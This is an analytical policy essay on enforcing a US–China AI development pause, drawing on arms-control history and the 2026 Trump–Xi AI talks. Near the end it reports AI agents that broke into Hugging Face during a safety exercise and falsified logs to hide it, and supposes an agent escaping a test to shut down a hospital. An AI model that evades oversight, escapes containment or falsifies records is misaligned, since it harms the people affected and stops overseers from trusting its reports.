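Plan A relies on each side being able to shut down or destroy the other's computing power. It assumes that inspectors would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. A country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, by the plan's estimate. To deter a breakout with the located chips, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running.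 If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The threat works only if a country would destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Forethought points out that nuclear deterrence suggests it would not. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking because they fear retaliation, and the same fear would discourage a wronged country from punishing a cheat.

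The table gives a rough estimate, based on Gan's payoffs, of the largest economic loss a wronged country would accept to destroy both sides' data centres instead of racing. It assumes that destroying them would bring the risk of catastrophe back to 10 percent. Losses are in units where survival is worth 1.

| Risk of catastrophe the government sees in a joint race | If destruction leaves it expecting half of the control over the future | If destruction leaves it expecting 30 percent |
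|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 |

A government that had come to doubt the danger and expected to be weaker afterwards would accept almost no loss, but the loss under Plan A would be huge. Forethought argues that the wronged country would also need the chip factories and robots destroyed, because otherwise the cheating country would quickly rebuild, and that by then these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

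The threat also favours the United States. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in the proportions they held before the deal. If each side destroyed the other's chips outside storage, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. Forethought concludes that China would therefore have little reason to carry out its threat. For the same reason, the United States might be tempted to carry out its own even if China had done nothing wrong. Storing chips in the 2040 proportions would remove that temptation, but the United States would be worse off if the deal collapsed and so less willing to sign.

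A switch that deters cheating also gives a rival leverage in unrelated disputes. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over tariffs, and in a mutual shutdown the United States would lose 30 and China 10. If Washington believed that a shutdown would follow failed talks, Nash's rule would move the tariff deal 10 points in China's favour. Aarne and Petrie discuss baseline rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights. If those rules kept hospitals and banks running whatever a rival decided, they would reduce both the leverage and the punishment for cheating.

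Other countries would want a say too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient territory instead of as sovereign states with their own interests. If Europe became a third AI power, some of its data centres would be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would have to trust China to punish a European breakout.

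### Agree on the response in advance

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council calls an inspection, the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. The council can then demand sanctions, more monitoring or the surrender of chips. Officials who met these deadlines would need about a week, far less than the two-month delay that shortened Gan's baseline agreement by eight months.

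But the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either can veto an inspection of its own territory.

The draft deals with this through what it calls protective actions. A signatory with credible evidence of a serious violation may act without the council's approval. It must start with measures such as sanctions, and may sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities only as a last resort or in an emergency. The signatory must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other signatories promise not to retaliate.

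These rules make a response more credible, because a limited strike under a known procedure looks less like the start of a war. The promise not to retaliate is the weakest part, because no one can hold a government to it when its data centres have just been bombed, and that government may regard the evidence as a pretext. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the country that acted can veto the verdict.

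The deadlines are suited to a breakout that takes months. With Plan A's growth in computing power, an intelligence explosion in 2040 could be over before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat credible, but if such a system had a 1 percent chance each year of acting on a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be nearly 10 percent.

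### Decide when the limits end

Plan A has a restart date because of doubts that a long pause would last. Astral Codex Ten explains that arms treaties tend to collapse, hidden chips would eventually give cheaters an advantage, and cheaper training would make secret projects easier. But a known end date gives each side a reason to cheat just before it. Plan A would therefore hand control of the most dangerous capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, to AI systems in about 2040, once everyone is sure the systems are trustworthy, while humans continue to decide policy. This would work only if each government was also convinced that the systems weren't secretly loyal to the other.

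Until then, the countries have to agree on when to raise the shared limit. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how governments would monitor and destroy each other's compute while giving almost no procedure for making decisions.

To address this gap, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which an organisation founded at the start sets the conditions for continuing development. This lets governments sign before they agree on what would make AI safe, but without knowing how the limits will end. A fixed end date alone is easy to verify, but AI companies would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts deciding when to end the limits could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently, and companies would work to pass its tests whether or not AI had become safe.

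Review dates let governments correct an agreement's terms earlier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, under which governments review the compute threshold at least once a year. A first review after three years, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would come too late for Gan's baseline agreement, which fails before month 19. Drafters also need to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. If the old limits stay in force, a country that benefits from them can block any change. If they lapse, the country with the better fallback can demand concessions to renew them.

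A country may also want to leave early. Scher and colleagues would require it to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, so the clause mainly gives the other countries a justification for stopping it.

Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving the agreement and doesn't ask for the chips. The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, signatories could leave in time to stay ahead.

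Easy exit makes signing safer, since a government that regrets the deal can get out. But it also lowers the chance that a country will be rewarded for complying. The table shows how high the yearly chance of withdrawal can be before a country does better by cheating, using the earlier yearly payoffs of 5 for an undetected breakout, 3 for joint compliance and 1 for racing, with a patience of 0.9.

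| Chance that a breakout is decisive | Highest yearly chance of withdrawal at which a country complies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 40% | 1% |

Even a small chance of withdrawal can wreck an agreement if a breakout could settle the contest. A generous exit clause does little harm when no breakout could be decisive, so negotiators should offer easy exit only if caps and quick responses have already made a decisive breakout unlikely.

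### Promise restraint after winning

A country that is behind may refuse to sign, or may attack, because it fears what the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, looks at how the United States could reassure such a country. Washington could ensure that breaking a promise would hurt it, for instance by staking its reputation on a public pledge. It could also make itself unable to threaten another country's survival.

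The first approach has two weaknesses. After gaining a decisive advantage, America might benefit so much from breaking its word that damage to its reputation would not matter, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. New leaders may also take over, or power may change the existing ones. Patell and Guest suggest controls on who may use the strongest systems, along with hardware that prevents AI from acquiring certain abilities. They think removing the option to break the promise is harder but more convincing.

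The reassurance does not have to be complete. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that America would get it and a 40 percent chance that America would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The rival then sees a 10 percent chance of losing its independence this way. Controls that cut the 40 percent to 20 would lower that chance to 5 percent, which may be enough to prevent an attack. The promise would have to cover companies as well as the government, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

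The same logic explains the paper's warning that commitment devices may help a rival coerce the United States. A rival gains nothing by demanding a promise that nobody would believe. Once the United States can bind itself, the rival can threaten sabotage unless it does, and can keep demanding more. A narrow promise not to threaten another state's survival leaves less room for this coercion than a device that lets the rival veto how the United States uses its AI.

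### The case against an enforceable pause

A sceptic can accept that racing is dangerous and still think that no clause can make a pause hold. As chips accumulate and algorithms improve, the time inspectors have to catch a breakout would shrink from months to hours. A country that cheated could copy its best models before its data centres were destroyed and keep its lead, while the country that punished it lost most of its economy. Every future American president and Chinese leader would have to fear AI enough to order the punishment anyway. If one didn't, the pause would collapse into a faster race between more evenly matched rivals, who would probably be more reckless as a result.

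The reply compares the pause with the no-deal outcome. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in an immediate race, 80 percent in a race after a collapsed pause, and 5 percent if the pause holds. The pause then lowers the total risk if its chance of collapse is below about 47 percent. If the three risks are instead 10, 50 and 2 percent, the limit is about 17 percent. Forethought makes a similar argument that a faster explosion matters little if disaster is nearly certain anyway, but a great deal if the original risk is 10 percent. It remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

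Most of the sceptic's argument also depends on the growing stock of chips. If countries capped chips early, a breakout would stay slow, so inspectors would need only a modest chance of finding it in time. The other side could then respond with something less ruinous than destroying both economies, such as cutting off chip supplies. An agreement can't ensure that future governments still fear AI, but a short pause with few new chips would require much less of them than the last years of Plan A. The sceptic's case is much stronger against Plan A in the late 2030s than against an early agreement to limit chips as well as training.

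## Compare the method with arms agreements that broke down

Negotiators have put review dates, exit clauses and staged exchanges into arms agreements for a century, so we can see how these provisions have worked. Each of the four cases below ended in failure or expiry.

| Agreement | Who broke away | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Japan, which gave notice in December 1934 | Much larger battleships from 1937 and war in 1941 |
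| US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea in secret, then the United States openly in 2002 | North Korean plutonium in 2003 and a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States, openly, in May 2018 | Iranian enrichment to 60 percent in 2021 and war in 2025 and 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the two sides let the treaty expire in 2026 | No limits, and so far no replacement |

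### The naval treaties

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan expected a battleship race if they couldn't agree on limits. Japanese moderates feared that a race would overburden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō also saw that limits would shrink the American fleet, the main threat to Japan.

The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had to abandon fourteen unfinished or planned ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Its navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions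 and knew that its delegates would settle for that. In return for the lower limit, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

These terms fit the method well on the Japanese side, since Japan expected to lose a race and accepted a smaller share with some compensation. The American threat was weaker than it looked, because Congress had little wish to finish the wartime building programme and later refused to pay even for the ships that the treaties allowed. Japan may therefore have made concessions to avoid a race that America would never have run.

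The Washington Treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the competition moved to cruisers. The next treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those as well. *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps, limits Japan to 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and the United States to 180,000, which is again a ratio of 60 percent. But the United States planned to complete only 150,000 tons by 1935 and had to spread its last three ships over the years to 1938. Until the first of those arrived, Japan would have 72 percent of the American tonnage. Japan's share therefore started high and was due to fall, much like the follower's share in the two-period example. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, before the United States could complete the last two ships.

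France and Italy did not accept the limits in the 1930 treaty, so Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let the United States, Britain or Japan build more if it judged that construction by a country outside the limits threatened its security. The other two could then increase their own tonnage in proportion. When Japan used the clause in 1936 to keep old submarines, the U.S. State Department accepted that Japan alone could judge its need. The clause let the parties raise one limit and keep the rest.

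By then Japan was already leaving. The Depression had hit it hard, and a faction of officers who wanted equality with the Western navies had gained control. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 under a clause that let one party end the treaty for everyone with two years' warning. The American secretary of state conceded that any nation had the right not to renew (Hull, 1934, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*).

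Japanese officials predicted that failed talks would do little harm. Their ambassador in Washington said he was not at all anxious about a naval race (Papers Past, *Full Security*, a newspaper report of the time). When Japan walked out of the next conference in January 1936, its spokesman also doubted that a race would follow (Papers Past, *Japan Withdraws*). If they believed this, they badly misjudged what would happen without a deal. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than the whole Japanese navy. Japanese planners reckoned that their fleet would fall from about 70 percent of the American one in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo was also draining Japan's oil reserves. Japan attacked in December 1941, which is broadly what Powell's theory of preventive war predicts.

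### An escalator clause against the main rival

In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty, without Japan, that capped battleships at 35,000 tons. Article 25 allowed a party to exceed the cap after three months of consultation if a country outside the treaty had done so (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

In early 1938 the three governments heard, as Time reported, that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. They asked Japan whether this was true, and it refused to say. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles explained that a weaker navy needs secrecy.

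The Americans now wanted to use the clause but couldn't show that Japan had exceeded the limit. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" and argued that Japan's refusal to give information was itself a danger to American security. A treaty on AI could avoid this problem by letting a refusal to answer trigger the response.

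On 30 June the three parties raised the cap to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Britain had wanted a lower figure and planned to stay at 40,000 for the time being. The parties responded in less than five months and kept a common limit, but the increase was too small. Japan had begun the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons.

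### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and American officials feared that larger reactors under construction could yield enough for about 30 a year. The Pentagon prepared plans to strike Yongbyon, but its commanders expected a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. North Korea also had a poor fallback if talks failed, because it had lost Soviet support and faced sanctions.

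In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors under inspection. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium only when a large part of the reactor project was complete, and to finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were ready. Because each side's most valuable concession came last, each had years to doubt the other.

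The Framework was not a treaty, and less than three weeks after it was signed, Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress. Fuel oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before the work was finished. North Korea was secretly buying uranium enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors at Yongbyon were monitoring plutonium and could not have detected these purchases.

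The Bush administration confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment in October 2002, and the United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from its spent fuel rods that year. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

North Korea could move so fast because the 8,000 rods had stayed in the country throughout the freeze. A pause that leaves chips in place has the same weakness. Washington's options had not improved, because a strike was as dangerous as in 1994 and the army was preparing to invade Iraq. Cutting off the oil was a credible punishment but too weak. American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far the enrichment programme had advanced by 2002. If it was small, Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium to punish a slower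 route to the bomb.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Before the 2015 deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that it could make enough material for a bomb in two to three months. Iran expected heavy sanctions to continue, and both governments took the possibility of war seriously.

The deal cut the number of enriching centrifuges to 5,060 for ten years. For fifteen years it also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. American negotiators chose these numbers to extend to a year the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Here the expected response shaped the terms directly, since the negotiators set the limits to leave a year in which to respond.

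The negotiators also planned for broken promises. Iran shipped out most of its uranium and removed most of its centrifuges before the main sanctions ended in January 2016. Any other party could restore United Nations sanctions within about a month, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Iran could stop complying if sanctions returned. Neither threat could bind a future American president. President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that his successor could revoke it.

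President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He expected sanctions to produce a better deal. Iran complied for another year and then broke the limits in steps, reaching 20 percent enrichment in January 2021. It began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

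Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan only the day before the attack, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day it began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The European parties restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

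The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that inspectors return (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). That week American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

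Brundage's warning applies closely here if Iran expects to be bombed whether or not it opens its sites. The attackers would also learn from inspections what had survived. The outside world now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the strikes.

### New START and its predecessors

American and Soviet leaders began limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when each expected the other to match any build-up. They sometimes showed restraint even without a treaty in force. The US Senate never ratified the treaty of 1979, yet both sides broadly kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. START I expired in December 2009, and neither side built up its forces in the fourteen months before the next treaty took effect. Neither had much to gain from adding to an arsenal that could already destroy the other country, so this restraint was close to self-enforcing.

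| Treaty | Signed | Strategic warheads allowed to each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000–3,500 | Never entered into force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The equal limits in New START don't obviously follow from what each side could expect without a treaty. When the countries exchanged data in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed launchers, already below the limits of 1,550 and 700. The United States had 1,800 and 882. Only the Americans had to cut, even though Russia was struggling to replace its ageing missiles. Either Washington placed little value on extra launchers, which is plausible, or both governments saw equal limits as the only fair outcome, regardless of how an arms race might have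 gone.

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he set conditions for resuming it, including an end to American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, without any large-scale build-up.

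In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. The treaty expired before Washington replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no interim arrangement (TWZ, 2026). In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* reported no dialogue between the two governments. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO was still speaking only of a possible future treaty with all the nuclear powers (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*).

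The United States wants limits on strategic forces to include China, which has never accepted any. New START had no equivalent of the 1930 escalator clause. Such a clause might have let the United States and Russia respond to the growth of China's forces without losing every limit. Analysts think each of the two countries could add hundreds of warheads within a few years, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. It is too early to tell whether they will.

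### Do the cases support the method?

In all four cases, the parties negotiated because they expected a bad outcome without an agreement. Two of the agreements failed when new leaders decided that having no agreement would not be so bad. Japan's officers were wrong about this. President Trump's judgment looks poor too, given that Iran went from enriching uranium to 3.67 percent to enriching it to 60 percent, although he might reply that the deal's limits would have started to expire anyway.

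Fallbacks match particular terms less closely. They explain Iran's one-year window and Japan's 60 percent fairly well, but New START's equal limits less well. Anyone who already knows the terms can usually describe a fallback that would have produced them. In a proper test, historians would estimate each side's fallback from documents written before the signing, then predict the terms without seeing them.

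These agreements show many signs of limited commitment, including short terms. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 ran for about six years each, and New START for ten. But governments also choose short terms because technology changes, which is why the Washington Treaty provided for a conference on new developments after eight years. Early benefits were rarer than the theory suggests. The 1930 cruiser schedule is the clearest example of early benefits, while the Agreed Framework delayed the largest benefits and gave both sides reason to stall.

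Secret cheating led directly to the end of only one of the four agreements. Japan gave notice, the United States announced its departure from the Iran deal, and New START expired after Russia had openly suspended it. Better inspection could not have prevented these exits, because nobody was hiding them. Inspection may well have deterred cheating while the agreements lasted, but drafters who concentrate on catching a breakout may neglect the more likely ending, in which a new government leaves openly. Most of the models in the earlier sections would not capture this ending, because they treat a country as a single actor.

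### The treaties that are missing

Agreements that governments never signed leave few records, and they probably differ from the ones we can study. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the need for intrusive inspection blocks most arms control, the signed treaties come mainly from the easier cases.

Suppose rivals consider 100 agreements, 50 easy to inspect and 50 hard (the numbers are invented). They sign 30 of the easy ones, of which 21 last, and five of the hard ones, of which one lasts. A historian would find that 22 of the 35 signed agreements lasted, or 63 percent. An agreement on AI would be hard to inspect, so the right figure for it is the 20 percent of signed agreements in that group that lasted.

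Choosing only failures creates the opposite bias. Changes of government helped end the naval treaties and the Iran deal, but the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases on the continent, has survived dozens of them. We can't say that new leaders cause collapse without asking why some agreements outlast them, and four cases are too few to answer that. We also can't observe what would have happened without the agreements. Congress, for example, might have left the American battleships unfinished anyway.

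### Where AI differs

Most of these breakdowns unfolded slowly. The Yamato took four years to build, so five months of consultation did the other navies little harm. North Korea tested a bomb almost four years after expelling the inspectors, and Iran reached 60 percent enrichment nearly three years after the American withdrawal. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow sixteenfold during the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required. An AI agreement would need much shorter notice periods, or a rule that freezes capacity during the notice period.

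Governments ordered the battleships and warheads, but private companies build most frontier AI and expect to profit from it. Each government would therefore have to control firms that could lobby against the next renewal. Scrapping battleships saved the American government hundreds of millions of dollars, which helped its leaders win support for the treaty at home, whereas a limit on AI would cost companies revenue and governments taxes.

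Past arms agreements also restricted items that were easier to count than those in an AI treaty would be. Even so, rumours in 1938 understated the size of Japan's new battleships by more than 15,000 tons, and the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium once its inspectors lost access. If an AI treaty capped only computing power, competition would probably shift to algorithms, as it shifted from battleships to cruisers after 1922, and inspectors would find algorithms harder to monitor than computing power.

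## Apply the method to the US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to talk about its dangers and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May to open government talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on US policy toward China, also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

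After the Washington summit in late September, both governments put the results in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

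On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. His speech included no commitment to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by AI. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers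 few results* (2026).

| Result | Who confirmed it | What was still open at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Whether the November session took place |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows an alert |
| Human control of military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Which actions count as major, and how anyone would check |
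| Joint guardrails | Trump, at a press conference | Everything except the name |

It is unclear whether the November session happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come on 17 November, and no public report of a separate session seems to have followed. Either government could claim that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the session. Other US–China bodies did announce their meetings, including farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI session may have taken place privately, but the lack of an announcement suggests that the dialogue had produced little to report.

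### What each side says about a race

Trump claims that the United States leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two. He also said that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After Shenzhen he added that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

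These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control, and that a country gains seven months by racing while its rival pauses. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with σ = 0.2, a country with an 18-month lead pauses whatever its rival does, even if it considers losing control no worse than losing the race. It would probably win anyway, so racing would mainly add to the risk of losing control.

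A government that claims such a lead and refuses to slow down may believe that its lead is smaller, or that racing adds little danger. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 but still gains seven months, the same country races even against a pausing rival unless it considers losing control at least 0.34 times as bad as winning is good. Trump's other remarks point towards a belief that racing adds little danger, since he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

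He may also be exaggerating to improve his bargaining position. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators did something similar in July, arguing that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If leaders on both sides come to believe their own exaggerations, they may be too optimistic to find terms that suit both.

Official Chinese statements reveal less about a race. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The ministry also wants to promote AI development, and it has called for human control without offering to slow down. Beijing might still accept a slowdown, but its public statements give Washington little reason to expect one.

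### Chip exports as evidence

A government's conduct is better evidence of its no-deal policy than its speeches, because acting requires it to give something up. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington kept chip export controls out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those controls. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which they had used to rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury was therefore preparing AI talks with China in the same month that it helped restrict China's computing power.

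China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the controls, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, but the summit went ahead. This suggests that Beijing values the wider relationship enough to keep talking while the controls are in force. Because they are in force, the controls already weaken China's fallback if the talks fail, whereas a threat to impose them later might be a bluff.

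Under the policy, China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he warned that China would then make its own. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish, so Beijing can't be sure the policy will last.

Tight chip controls make any later agreement harder to enforce. Cutting off chips is one of the few punishments that the United States would probably carry out if China broke an agreement, but it can't withhold chips that it has already stopped selling. In the example based on Gan's payoffs, a cutoff lowered the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 1.5, and a 41 percent chance of timely discovery was enough to deter it. If China had already learned to manage without American chips, a cutoff might lower the value only to 2.3, and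 deterrence would then require a 78 percent chance of timely discovery. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, so this punishment may already be becoming less effective.

### Why an incident channel can hold

Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. To use invented numbers, if Washington says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that Beijing mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning cuts that chance to 1 percent, which reduces the expected harm by 4 units. The United States should therefore send the warning whenever admitting the accident would do it less than 4 units of harm. This reasoning doesn't depend on trust, because Washington would gain by sending the warning even if China never sent one back.

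A limit on development, by contrast, needs inspectors and a credible response to violations if the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by secretly breaking the limit.

The channel would still fail in some cases. If the accident happened in a secret military programme, Washington might lose 10 by admitting it, so it would stay silent. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the country receiving a warning would need evidence. Good evidence may be hard to get. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

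Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they don't know of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. After the September summit, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

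Earlier channels show how such arrangements break down. The two militaries have discussed safety at sea under an agreement signed in 1998, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two governments also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of American government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this more to the channel's staffing than to politics.

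A channel can recover from a 20-month break, as the maritime talks did. A pause on development probably couldn't recover from a break that long, because in Gan's baseline a follower could catch up with a paused leader in well under 20 months. But if a channel closes during a dispute over Taiwan, it is unavailable when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The AI talks began inside trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them too.

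### Human control of military decisions

Bessent gave two standards for the military understanding. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

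Whether such a promise holds depends on which decision it covers. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders have little reason to break that promise, because few would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. But in a fast air or drone battle, the side that stops waiting for human approval may shoot first, so each side has a reason to cheat. Outsiders would struggle to detect the cheating, since an officer who approves every recommendation within a second looks much like one who considers each of them.

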